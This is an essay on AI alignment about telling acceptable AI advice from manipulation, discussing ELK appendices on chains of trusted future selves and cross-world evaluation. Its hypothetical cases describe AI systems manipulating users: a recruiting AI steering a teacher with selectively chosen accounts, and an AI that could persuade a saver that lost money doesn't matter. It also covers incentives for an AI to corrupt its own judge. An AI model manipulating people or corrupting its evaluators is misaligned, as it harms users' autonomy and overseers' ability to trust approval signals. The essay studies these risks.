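# Judging an AI's influence on people by what their trusted future selves would endorse

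## Why later approval does not show that an AI's influence was acceptable

AI systems that advise people can change what those people want as well as help them get it. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. A person's later satisfaction is a poor standard, because the influence may have produced it. Under one family of proposals, the judgement falls to future selves whom the person has reason to trust, and those selves can pass it on to later ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) published the fullest version in two appendices to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. The idea came up again in the comments under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay in which the safety researcher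 Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that manipulation has any definition precise enough to build into an AI.

### Two teachers change careers

Suppose two schoolteachers, Maya and Ruth, each ask an AI whether to leave teaching for a job in software sales. Maya's AI asks what she likes about teaching, sets out the pay and hours in both jobs, explains how much of a salesperson's income depends on commission, and suggests that she spend a day with someone who does the work. Maya changes jobs, and five years later she is glad she did.

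Ruth's AI belongs to a company that earns a fee for every recruit. Over several months, it brings up the salary on evenings when she has complained about marking. It passes on genuine accounts from former teachers who wish they had left sooner, but none from those who went back. Whenever she mentions her pupils, it treats her attachment to them as guilt she should get over. Ruth makes the move too, and gradually comes to care more about income and status than about teaching. Five years later, she is just as sincerely glad that she moved.

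Most people would say that Maya received advice and Ruth was manipulated. Surveying the two women after five years would not reveal the difference. The words themselves don't help much either, because, as Byrnes points out, people tend to choose between "counsel" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence.

People do act on this sort of advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 75% later reported following its advice, and their well-being did not improve. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised AI models, describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice.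 Few people followed the badly justified advice, so people have some protection against poor reasons, but Ruth's AI gave her reasons that looked good.

### Approval, truth and unchanged wishes

The most natural test, asking the person afterwards, is unreliable because the AI's influence can itself produce the approval. Byrnes gives the standard objection in a footnote, which is that a brainwashed person would, by definition, be very happy to have been brainwashed. The more thorough the influence, the more likely it is to pass the test. The test also creates a bad incentive, because an AI that aims at later approval can get it either by improving the person's life or by making the person easier to please, and Christiano and colleagues warn that the second might be much easier.

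Some evidence from real use supports this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

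Once a distortion had visibly happened, ratings depended on the type of distortion. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved more than average, and most of those the team describes kept the beliefs. Users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). These figures need some care, because the classifiers could detect a completed distortion only when the user said something revealing in the same conversation. Regret was often what marked a message as a distorted action, so the low ratings for those cases partly result from the method. The high ratings for beliefs do too, since remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs of adoption. Still, it is hard to see how users could mark down an AI for a belief they do not realize is false.

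A second test would require the AI to say only true things. Ruth's AI passes this test, even though it chose which true accounts she read, and when, and she drew the conclusion that anyone would draw from that selection. The test can't simply require the AI to say everything relevant, because every adviser has to leave most things out and put the rest in some order. Someone then has to decide which selection would have been fair, and that is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

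Another option, forbidding any influence that changes what the person wants, would rule out too much. It would exclude what Ruth's AI did, but also what Maya's did, since Maya wanted to stay in teaching until she learned something that changed her mind. An AI that could never change what people want by informing them could hardly advise anyone.

### Plans, factual beliefs and basic values

The last test is ambiguous because "what the person wants" covers several things. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, separates them in his exchange with Byrnes. Harms planned to drive home from work through a small town, then learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour. His belief about the road changed, and his plan changed with it, but he still wanted to get home and enjoy the comfort of being there. Similarly, he is happy for an AI to tell him that a shop is closed, but he does not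 want one to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes had argued that even plain true information can change what a person wants. After Harms's reply, he added a note that he might have overstated the point.

The distinction resolves much of the teachers' case. Maya changed a factual belief when she learned about commission, and changed a plan when she applied for a different job. Ruth came to care less about her pupils, which is a change in a basic value, something she cared about for its own sake.

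It does not settle every case. In the pig example, a listener might say that he always cared about suffering but had not known how much pigs suffer, in which case the stories corrected a factual belief. Harms would say that they changed a value. Both descriptions can fit the same man hearing the same true stories, and it is not obvious what further fact would decide between them. People's basic values also change in ways they welcome, through friendships, books or having children, so a ban on all such change would rule out growth as well as manipulation. Sharma and colleagues have a related problem. They call a value judgement distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's own values. This works as long as those values don't change, but after five years Ruth's judgements may be fully authentic to the values she has by then.

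The timing of the judgement is a better guide. The influence has already shaped a person who judges it in hindsight, so Byrnes holds that she should ideally judge it before it starts. That test separates the two teachers. Ruth would have refused if she had been told beforehand that the AI would show her only the accounts of people who were glad to have left, timed for her worst evenings. Maya would have had little reason to object to a list of pay figures and a day in an office. One commenter under the essay gives the starker example of heroin, which many people do not want to try even though they predict that they would enjoy it and want more.

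Judging in advance also has a weakness, because the person knows least at that point. Another commenter notes that some people consent to coaching or therapy and later conclude that the coach or therapist manipulated them. They consented based on a prediction about the helper's character and ability, and that prediction was wrong. Similarly, Ruth could refuse a scheme only if somebody had described it to her. A person who judges everything by her current views also loses the benefit of what she would learn later, including things that would rightly change her mind.

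### How persuasive current systems are

This matters more if AI systems can substantially influence people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they can. The preprint, first posted in June 2026 and since revised, was backed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Each participant talked with an AI instructed to persuade, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI on a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

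In three of the experiments the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The human side came in five groups:

- laypeople chosen at random
- laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament
- world-championship debaters
- debaters who had also practised against the AI with a coaching tool
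- 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them

Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes 13.9 points further than the control conversation. They moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters, 4.1 further than the coached debaters and 5.9 further than the canvassers. Among participants who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, against 24–34% in the human groups. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control. Conversations with canvassers, whose firm used to raise money for the charity, raised it by about 7 pence.

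The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. This is probably the paper's most damaging result for the test of later approval, because people can feel well informed whether or not what they were told was accurate.

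This evidence has limits. Persuasion is not the same as manipulation, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that a fast supply of accurate information could leave people better informed. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers about policy or a small donation, which are smaller matters than changing a career, let alone a basic value. Most of the effect also faded. Five to ten months after the three policy experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But most of these effects came from short, separate conversations. Ruth talked with the same AI for months, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

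### What an honest AI could report

Ruth could ask the AI what it is doing to her, but that helps only if it answers honestly, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee honesty about things people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows, including what people cannot observe, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the series that end with the diamond in view. In some of those, a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera. An AI that correctly predicts the picture has presumably worked this out, and the task is to train it to say so. Training it on questions people can already answer may not be enough. An AI that reports the truth and one that reports what a human viewer would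 believe give the same answers to those questions, and their answers differ only when the human is fooled.

The report concentrates on a limited form, narrow elicitation, which asks for truthful answers only to questions that already have an unambiguous meaning for the person asking. "Did I eat today?" and "Have you left out the teachers who went back?" are such questions, and with an honest answer to the second, Ruth could have seen through much of what happened to her. "Was I subtly manipulated?" does not qualify. Subtle manipulation changes someone's conclusions in a way they would not accept but cannot detect, and it may work through causes they have no concepts for. Narrow elicitation lets the AI treat such causes as chance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man, Bob, who is asked for a random number and says seven. Even if tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice, "randomness"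 is an acceptable explanation, because the questioner had no other in mind. A seemingly chance remark that sets someone on a new career could be explained the same way, even if an AI had picked it out of thousands for that effect.

Christiano and colleagues ask whom a person would trust to judge if they had honest answers to plain questions about what has happened to them, rather than trying to make the AI detect subtle manipulation. Narrow elicitation would supply those answers. Most people on most days would trust themselves tomorrow, fed, safe and slightly better informed, though they could also choose a wiser friend or an AI they had good grounds to trust. That delegate picks the next one in the same way, and the AI chooses what to do now by predicting the verdict of someone far along the chain.

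## Letting each future self choose the next one to trust

Indirect normativity means setting an AI's goal through somebody's judgement instead of writing the goal down. Early in their appendix on the subject, Christiano and colleagues rule out simply asking an AI how good the consequences of each action would be, even if it answered honestly. "Good" has no unambiguous meaning, so narrow elicitation does not cover the question. The question also gets harder for consequences further in the future. A future might contain some alien form of life, and a person today may lack the concepts to work out whether that life matters morally.

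She can answer smaller questions, though, such as whether she likes what would happen to her over the next 24 hours and which of two people she would rather leave a decision to. Christiano and colleagues base the whole proposal on her ability to answer those two questions.

### The procedure

The AI starts with a large set of possible worlds, one for each action it might take now. It also considers what it might do later in each world, much as a chess program considers replies to replies. Most of these worlds contain people who could serve as delegates, and today's person compares them.

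In the report's example, a person compares two candidates, herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door and herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She can look at predicted camera footage of both, ask the AI how each would answer her questions, and use narrow elicitation to check that they really are as they appear. If one missed a meal and the other ate, she will probably prefer the one who ate. This is a local judgement, meaning that she decides how much she likes what happens to each self over a short period, without estimating long-run consequences such as what the hungry self would go on to decide about the far future.

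In a world without chance, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Today's person picks the delegate whose decisions she most trusts, out of all the people in all the worlds the AI is considering. Call this delegate H1.
2. H1 picks H2 in the same way. Nobody can actually ask H1, who lives in the future, so the AI predicts her choice.
3. The AI predicts whom H2 would pick, then whom H3 would pick, and carries on for a long time.
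4. The AI predicts how much the final delegate, the one at the end of this long sequence, would like each action it could take now. It takes the action she would like best.

Each delegate chooses from the same set of worlds, so H2 need not live in H1's future. She could come from a world where the AI did something different this morning. Nobody lives through the chain before the AI acts, because the AI only predicts it. Whether any AI could make these predictions is a separate problem.

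In footnotes, Christiano and colleagues say they expect the AI to use the same shortcuts it would use for any long-range planning, rather than work through every world in detail. They would also help the person with her comparisons. For example, two AI systems could debate which delegate she should prefer, each supporting its case with questions that narrow elicitation can answer. They think the same scheme could work for a firm or a group of friends.

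The numbered version of the procedure first finds a delegate and then asks for a verdict on the world. Another footnote makes a more substantial change by having every delegate do both, as they would in practice. Tomorrow's self would have opinions about what is happening around her and about whom to trust next, and both would become more refined along the chain. An AI could therefore learn a good deal from the early delegates, who want food and safety, long before it knew anything about what the late ones think about alien life.

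Christiano later explained, in answer to a reader's question, that he would ideally have each delegate say only what they want their own future to look like, much as they might give their AI instructions. The AI would then work out whether it could bring that future about. Suppose the delegates of 2050 ask for something that the AI cannot do because it failed to build up resources in the 2030s. The AI would count that failure against the course of action that led there and look for a better one. The delegates would never need to assess the 2030s, or even know that anything had gone wrong then.

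### Why the default delegate is oneself tomorrow

People have reason to trust themselves tomorrow because tomorrow's self is nearly the same person. She has the same memories and habits of thought plus one more day's experience, and a day is short enough to inspect. Christiano and colleagues say a person might choose somebody else when she is about to die or when she thinks another person would decide more wisely. They add that most of the time they might prefer to think for longer before handing over, even if they suspected someone else was wiser.

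The chain lets people value things they don't yet understand. Today's person has no opinion about the alien life, but she has one about whether to trust herself after a night's sleep and a day's reading, and that later self has one about whether to trust the next. Eventually the chain may reach selves who have developed the concepts they need, and today's person can adopt their conclusions. Patients do something similar when they choose a radiologist to read a scan they can't interpret. But a patient can check how often the radiologist has been right, while nobody has a track record of judging the world of 2080, so the only evidence for trusting a self late in the chain is how she came about.

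Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a strawberry. If an AI has assembled a strawberry-like object from scratch, the question "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer, because no one has settled which arrangements of atoms count. It works better to ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They hope that people could likewise confirm that their own thinking had gone well by tracing its history. On this view, each step towards a future self has to be one that the person before it could check, so nobody today has to recognise wisdom in a stranger from 2080.

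### What the proposal takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues are modest about all this. They say that they do not mean the definition to be fully precise, or even necessarily desirable. They offer it to show that narrow elicitation might be enough to get good results from a powerful AI, so that researchers need not hold out for an AI that can explain everything it knows. They also list four assumptions that the proposal needs:

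- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future humans have worked out what is good, and to do the basics in the meantime, going by current moral views. Doing the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources and keeping people safe.
- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at a level at least as complex as the reasoning in the report itself.
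- The people in the chain are basically reasonable, and can reason about their own situation at that level too.

The first two amount to what Christiano has elsewhere called strategy stealing. Roughly, an AI that works for people can copy whatever a hostile AI would do to gain power, and hold that power for them until they know what they want. The AI then doesn't have to foresee the moral opinions of distant delegates in any detail, as long as it can foresee that they would hate to be dead or powerless.

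This also means that the proposal depends on careful people staying competitive, regardless of how good their judgement is. If protecting people took too many resources, AI systems that didn't do it could outgrow the ones that did, and a careful person's chain might never reach its wiser delegates. Christiano and colleagues say their main priority is for people who take the conservative path to remain competitive.

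The waiting assumption is less neutral than it looks, because some decisions can't wait. A couple in their early forties who are unsure whether to have a child will have decided by default within a few years. So will a country unsure whether to save a disappearing species. An AI that does the basics by current moral views would settle such questions by those views too, and the later delegates would have to live with the result.

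### Chance and regret

The AI can't pick "me tomorrow, fed and rested" directly, because its actions have uncertain results. It can pick an action that will probably lead to that self, but might lead to one who slept badly or, less probably, one in hospital. At each step of the chain, the AI therefore chooses a probability distribution over delegates. If D₁ is the distribution over tomorrow's selves, the AI would choose the next distribution, D₂, to get the highest expected score from a delegate drawn at random from D₁. It would then choose D₃ by the scores of delegates drawn from D₂, and so on.

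This requires combining the opinions of people who may disagree. If the self in hospital scores her options from 0 to 1,000 and the rested self uses a scale from 0 to 10, the one in hospital could determine the result despite being unlikely. Christiano and colleagues say that the questions about aggregation are not straightforward but that they believe they can be resolved, and they don't discuss them further.

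They give one reason why a person might prefer a distribution even if she could have a single favourite. She may suspect adverse selection, here meaning that whoever ranks highest is unusually likely to choose badly. A salesman who seems more trustworthy than everyone else may have worked to seem that way. Spreading the choice over many good candidates limits how much harm any one of them can do.

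A harder case is the delegate who wishes the AI had acted differently earlier. Suppose H5 would like to hand over to herself the next day, but the AI has no way of getting her any food that night, so she has no good tomorrow to choose. She would prefer that the AI had done something else a week ago. The AI needs this information because the purpose of predicting H5 is to avoid leading anyone into her situation. But acting on it means going back and choosing a different path, one that doesn't include H5.

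She might not mind if all she would lose is a hungry evening. Ruth has more to lose. Suppose that in her new life she works out how the AI did it. If she reports this as a mistake, the AI will choose a path on which she stays a teacher, and the woman making the report, with her new friends and ambitions, will never exist, so she has an obvious motive to say that everything is fine.

Christiano acknowledged this problem in the same exchange and said it wasn't clear how to handle it. He thought it was basically a problem for any approach when the later self regrets something about her own early thinking, but more distinctive to this one when she dislikes something the AI did early on and is too attached to her life to want it undone. More generally, he said that if delegates look for signs that a possible future is "theirs" and favour it for that reason, they will never send the AI back to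 try something better, and the AI will lose its incentive to prepare for their needs.

### Asking the 2029 self about 2030

In the previous section, judging an influence before it started separated the two teachers better than judging it afterwards. The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato applied the same distinction to the ELK report in a 2022 post, *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*. In the report's basic training scheme, an AI learns to predict outcomes by seeing what followed earlier actions. A human then judges the predicted outcomes of a new action before the AI carries it out. If the human instead judged the outcome after living through it, the AI would again have an incentive to make people easier to please. Solving narrow elicitation would not remove this incentive, because the AI could answer every plain question truthfully and still gain from having changed the judge.

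Uesato mainly warns that an evaluation made in advance can unintentionally turn into one made in hindsight, which he calls hindsight creep. Suppose an evaluator today looks at a predicted future full of unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. She can't tell whether it is good, so she asks instead whether the people in it seem happy, but manipulated people may seem very happy. The choice of evidence can have the same effect. An evaluator who reads future people's reports about their lives, instead of looking at footage of those lives, has already left the judgement to them.

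Christiano replied to the post with an example of what the chain is for. If he were watching someone in 2030, he might not be able to tell whether things were going well for them, and he would not want to defer to them either. He would defer to a person in 2029 about whether 2030 looks good, and he could rely on that person because he would already have deferred to a person in 2028 about whether 2029 was going well.

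The year 2029–30 has already shaped the 2030 self, but the 2029 self can still refuse it. Today's person could refuse it too, though she might not understand a world several years off. The 2029 self is only a year away from that world and knows most of what she needs to decide.

But her independence covers only that one year. If something distorted her values in 2027, she will use those distorted values to judge 2030, and the 2026 self, looking ahead, was the last one who could have caught the distortion. The method therefore works only if each self judges the next one correctly.

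Another difficulty is that the first self may not trust the last, even when each self seems to trust the next. Suppose we ask Ruth, at the start, whether she would trust herself a week from now, after reading one more true account by a former teacher. She would say yes, and a week later she would say the same about the week after that. After about 260 such weeks, the chain reaches a woman who cares more about status than about her pupils. The original Ruth might have been appalled to be shown that woman on the first day.

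Today's person can't veto where the chain ends up. She would use a veto against later selves who had learned things she can't yet appreciate, as well as those who had gone wrong, and this would defeat much of the procedure's purpose. Instead, she can ask plain questions at every step. These are enough to expose the one-sided choice of accounts in Ruth's case, but not subtle manipulation. To address that, Christiano and colleagues bring in the opinions of other selves the person might have become.

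Uesato and Christiano disagree about how hard the individual judgements would be. Uesato thinks delegates who compare possible futures face essentially the same challenge as people today, because they may also have to evaluate worlds very different from their own. He expects them to need similar help, such as structured debates between AI systems. Christiano agrees that people in 2022 could not judge realistic long-term futures. His team privately called the bad ones "flourishing-prime" because they would be so hard to distinguish from flourishing. But he expects each link in the chain to require little more than the judgement people already use to decide what to do tomorrow. Human reasoning would not have to improve as fast as AI does, because people could take their time while their AI protected them.

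Christiano also thinks of the judgement as something like a whitelist. The person decides in advance what she wants to influence her, which is easier than inspecting each thing the AI does for signs of manipulation. Normal food, normal air and the ordinary business of life would presumably be on the list. It is harder to decide whether other people should be. Christiano mentions a worry he credits to Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, that our views develop largely through social life, where people compete with each other. Once some of those people have AI advisers, it may be hard to separate the social influence we want from manipulation.

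Christiano's answer seems right for a world that changes slowly. If daily life changed as much in one year as it used to in a decade, the 2029 self would understand 2030 little better than we would. The natural remedy is to shorten the steps to a month or a day, and the appendix uses 24 hours. Shorter steps make each judgement easier, but many more judgements have to be right.

### Whether errors accumulate

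Most people's first objection would probably be that if each delegate has a small chance of choosing badly, a long chain creates many opportunities for a bad choice. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong.

Suppose the chain moves one day at a time, has the same probability *p* of going wrong each day regardless of what happened before, and never recovers once it has gone wrong. The share of chains still on course after *n* days is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

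| Chance of failure per day | Still on course after 10 years | Still on course after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 16% |
| 0.1% | under 3% | practically none |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth or has a good way to measure it. A daily failure rate of 0.1%, or one day in 1,000, would be hard to notice in anyone's life, but it ruins nearly every chain within a decade. To have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a chain would need a daily failure rate of about 0.003%, or one day in 35,000.

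Both simplifications matter a great deal. Suppose chains go wrong at the bad rate of 0.1% a day, but each one that has gone wrong also has a 1% chance per day of getting back on course. In the long run, about 91% of chains will be on course at any given time. So the proposal depends more on whether delegates can undo their mistakes than on whether they make them. They can undo many, since a delegate who skipped meals or slept badly will notice and want to do better. But a delegate whose basic values have shifted will see nothing to correct, and will pick a successor who shares the new values. The pessimistic table is a reasonable picture of errors like that.

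The assumption that failures are independent could mislead in either direction. If one person in ten has a 1% chance of going wrong each day and everyone else is safe, the average is still 0.1% a day, but about 90% of chains last the ten years. On the other hand, if millions of people rely on AI systems with the same flaw, they could all go wrong in the same week, leaving few people on course to notice.

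Christiano and colleagues answer the objection by noting that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and that tomorrow's self makes choices about the day after. Anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions eventually is relying on this same "bucket brigade", named after the lines of people who passed water along to put out a fire. They call the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. People in the chain could also be as cautious about growth and learning as people are now. Our future selves might still fail to work out what to do, but they will have generations to grow and could build any tool we might have built, so if they can't solve the problem, there is not much hope that anyone will.

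This is a good reply to someone who thinks that the chain creates a new danger. The 69% in the table should be compared with the same person's prospects over ten years without the chain, which aren't 100% either. The objection that small errors build up applies equally to ordinary life over the same period.

It is less reassuring about whether the chain ends somewhere good. Christiano and colleagues say this is not at all clear, and Christiano told Uesato that he didn't have much confidence that people would choose their course well even without any worries about AI. People drift into lives that their younger selves would have had good reason to refuse, and a persistent colleague could have done to Ruth roughly what her AI did.

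The reply also works only if the AI leaves the daily failure rate about the same, and there is reason to doubt that. In ordinary life, tomorrow comes from a handful of options that nobody has searched through, whereas the proposed AI searches an enormous number of possible tomorrows for the one that today's person likes best. Suppose that one tomorrow in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that also makes it look slightly better than all the others. Someone who takes the days as they come will encounter the flaw about once in 27 years, but someone whose AI always finds the best-looking tomorrow will encounter it on the first day.

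The footnote about adverse selection suggests that Christiano and colleagues had seen a problem of this kind. Choosing a varied set of good candidates would help. Examining the favourite more closely would not reveal her flaw, which is hidden by assumption, but the flaw might show in what she later wants if the AI compared her with the other selves who looked almost as good.

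## Asking the selves who were not influenced

If a clever acquaintance talked someone into a position she would never really endorse, simple questions about tomorrow's self would not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that has few visible effects at first but completely changes someone's long-term values. In either case, an outside observer might not notice anything unusual that day.

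Narrow elicitation can't detect subtle manipulation. The AI wouldn't even have to mention that someone's neurons were full of tiny machines if the machines weren't doing much yet. The proposal in the appendix on subtle manipulation therefore doesn't depend on the AI reporting it, but on manipulation being rare by default. Manipulating a person requires selecting an action very carefully, so most of the alternative actions would have led that person to a different conclusion.

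### The paperclip advertisement

In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for one viewer, whom we'll call Daniel. Daniel watches it and gets on with his life. Five years later, after much thought, he decides that paperclips are great and devotes his time to making them. He can look back over how he reached this view without noticing anything wrong.

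An AI that relies on Daniel's considered opinion will conclude that things have turned out very well, and will help him make more paperclips. It also has no reason to warn him about the advertisement beforehand. The chain of delegates doesn't solve this by itself, because each day Daniel would see nothing wrong with the man he would become the next day.

Suppose we start instead from the moment before Daniel saw the advertisement. He could have seen any of many advertisements, and he doesn't know how any of them would affect his values, so he would be as willing to delegate to the future Daniel who saw a car advertisement as to the one who saw the paperclip advertisement. The AI can then predict what all these Daniels will think in five years. Almost all of them will think the paperclip outcome is pretty bad, and one will think it is wonderful. The AI only needs to find that Daniel ended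 up with something he probably wouldn't like, on average across the futures that looked equally good to him at the start, so nobody needs to know how the advertisement works or even that anyone manipulated him.

The AI averages only over futures that look equally good. Daniel cares whether he eats, so the AI doesn't average across both the Daniels who had dinner and those who went hungry. It gets him dinner and then averages over the things he had no opinion about.

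### Counting the other selves

A commenter under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* restated the idea in 2026 as a rule. The AI takes an action if and only if the long-term future selves who would result from all its available actions like that action in aggregate. The commenter has low confidence in this reading and says it simplifies the proposal. In the fuller version, people combine opinions at each step of the chain, and they may ignore selves with crazy beliefs or a clearly unacceptable history. The commenter also recalls that Lukas Finnveden, after more thought, came to see the problem as harder and the appendix's sketch as insufficient.

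To write this rule and its simpler rival as formulas, let S(*i*, *a*) be the score that the self produced by action *i* gives to the outcome of action *a*, where *i* and *a* come from the same list of *n* actions.

Same-world evaluation means judging an action by the approval of the future self whom that very action produces. The AI picks the action *a* with the highest value of:

S(*a*, *a*)

Cross-world evaluation means judging an action by the combined approval of the future selves whom many different possible actions would produce. The AI picks the action *a* with the highest value of:

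[S(1, *a*) + S(2, *a*) + … + S(*n*, *a*)] / *n*

The commenter's rule is a yes-or-no test, and several actions or none might pass it, so the formulas rank the actions instead. They combine opinions with a simple mean, though there are other ways to do this.

Suppose Daniel might see one of four advertisements, for paperclips, a car, coffee or a holiday. The scores below are invented, and each column shows the opinions of the Daniel who saw that advertisement.

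| Outcome after the advertisement for | Paperclip Daniel | Car Daniel | Coffee Daniel | Holiday Daniel | Same-world score | Cross-world score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| A car | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Coffee | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.75 |
| A holiday | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.75 |

Under same-world evaluation, the AI shows Daniel the paperclip advertisement, because it scores 10 and the others score 7. Under cross-world evaluation, the AI shows him one of the others, because they score 5.75 and the paperclip advertisement scores only 2.5. Paperclip Daniel is equally enthusiastic in both cases, but under cross-world evaluation his opinion counts for only a quarter of the total.

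The other three Daniels have to judge a world they never lived in. The commenter replies that they can ask the AI what the world would look like if they had seen the advertisement. The AI answers this sort of question honestly, so it tells them the world would be full of paperclips, and almost all of them hate that world.

How well this protects Daniel depends on how rare conversion is. If a share *p* of the Daniels love paperclips, the paperclip outcome scores 10*p* and the ordinary outcomes score 7 − 5*p*, so the paperclip outcome wins when *p* is above 7/15, or about 47%. If two of the four advertisements had converted him, it would have won by 5 to 4.5. Cross-world evaluation can therefore protect Daniel against an influence that only a rare, carefully chosen action would produce, but not against one that most available actions would produce.

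Real persuasion may not be rare in the required sense. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI changed people's opinions without having to find one message in a thousand. Different wordings would probably have moved people in the same direction, so an AI that averaged over wordings would treat the shift as normal. The persuaded participants would look unusual only if the AI also averaged over conversations in which it argued for the opposite position or talked about something else.

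### Why the judge should come from another world

So far the manipulator has been a marketer, but Daniel's own AI might also have a reason to manipulate him. If his future self judges the AI's work, the AI has an incentive to make him easier to please.

Suppose an AI manages a woman's savings for 20 years. It could invest them well, or it could lose half of them and persuade her that money doesn't matter. She would end up content either way, and perhaps more content in the second case. But if the version of her from the first case judges the second, she can ask how much money is left. The AI then gains nothing by persuading the version who lost the money, because she isn't the judge.

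Christiano and colleagues therefore want to separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. The evaluator would look at predicted video of that world and ask plain questions about it, as people do in their example of the diamond in the vault. They describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns from rewards in the situation it has brought about, so it can gain by corrupting the source of the reward. Decoupling lets the AI learn how good a situation is from a source outside it.

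The forum discussion *counterfactual control incentives* describes a simpler construction with the same purpose. The AI's score depends on a model of the user's original opinions, which removes its incentive to control the opinions it has influenced. But the original opinions stay fixed, so the AI would keep judging its work by what Daniel thought before he learned anything new. Cross-world evaluation lets the judges keep learning, because most of them learn in worlds that the action being judged did not affect.

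A simple mean still gives each self one vote on his own world, so the judges aren't completely independent of the influence they're judging. Without that vote, the paperclip outcome's score in Daniel's table falls from 2.5 to 0, and the ordinary outcomes' scores fall from 5.75 to about 5.3. The AI still gains something by pleasing the self it influences, but his vote makes up a quarter of the total with four actions and a thousandth with 1,000.

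This also helps with regret, because Ruth's motive to hide the AI's mistake matters much less if 1,000 other selves also report on her world.

The drawback is that the judge may want different things from the people who live in the world being judged. Christiano and colleagues list this among several serious complications, though they think the basic idea can probably work. Suppose Maya had stayed in teaching and had to judge the life of the Maya who left. She might rate it lower because it has no pupils in it, even though the other Maya doesn't miss them.

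A considerate judge would allow for tastes that differ from her own, much as a good parent chooses a birthday present by what the child would like. But a judge who allowed for every taste would also approve of paperclips for paperclip Daniel, since he does love them. She has to respect some of the tastes she finds in the other world and discount others, which is close to the original problem of telling good influence from bad. I think this complication is more serious than the appendix suggests.

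### When somebody else is doing the manipulating

Suppose the marketer has already picked the paperclip advertisement, and Daniel's AI decides only whether to lock the door. Every Daniel it considers will see the same advertisement, whether or not the door is locked, and will love paperclips in five years, so averaging over them achieves nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore expand the set of possible worlds to cover the different actions an attacker could have taken, as well as those the AI could take.

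They think this might be possible because the marketer, to choose the advertisement, had to work out what many different advertisements would do to Daniel. An equally capable AI on Daniel's side should be able to work that out too, and it would find that he doesn't value paperclips in most of the worlds that look equally good to him. Even if this AI honestly answers plain questions about what will happen, it is uncertain whether it could be made to answer questions about choices that someone else never made.

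The AI might also be less capable than the attacker. It might infer only that somebody is probably trying to influence Daniel, and be unable to list the advertisements the attacker considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the same general reasoning that lets the AI predict the attack would also let it predict what Daniel would have thought if the attack had not happened. They call this plausible but far from certain.

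In a separate exchange with Wei Dai about AI-written messages, Christiano made the related argument that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. In his simplest case, an AI tries to estimate what someone would conclude after ideal reflection, using what that person actually concludes as evidence. Suppose an attacker sends Daniel a message that should raise his opinion of paperclips by three points. If Daniel's AI knows everything the attacker knows, it also expects a rise of three points and can allow for it in its estimate. The attacker may still mislead Daniel, but can't predict which way the message will shift the AI's estimate.

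The case is harder if the message is something an honest person might have written. The attacker could draft several natural remarks about ethics and send whichever one pushes Daniel furthest. Daniel's AI can tell which way the remark pushes him, but it sees only the remark that arrives, so it doesn't know whether a friend happened to say it. Christiano expects that after a few such remarks the AI would notice that the errors keep going in the same direction.

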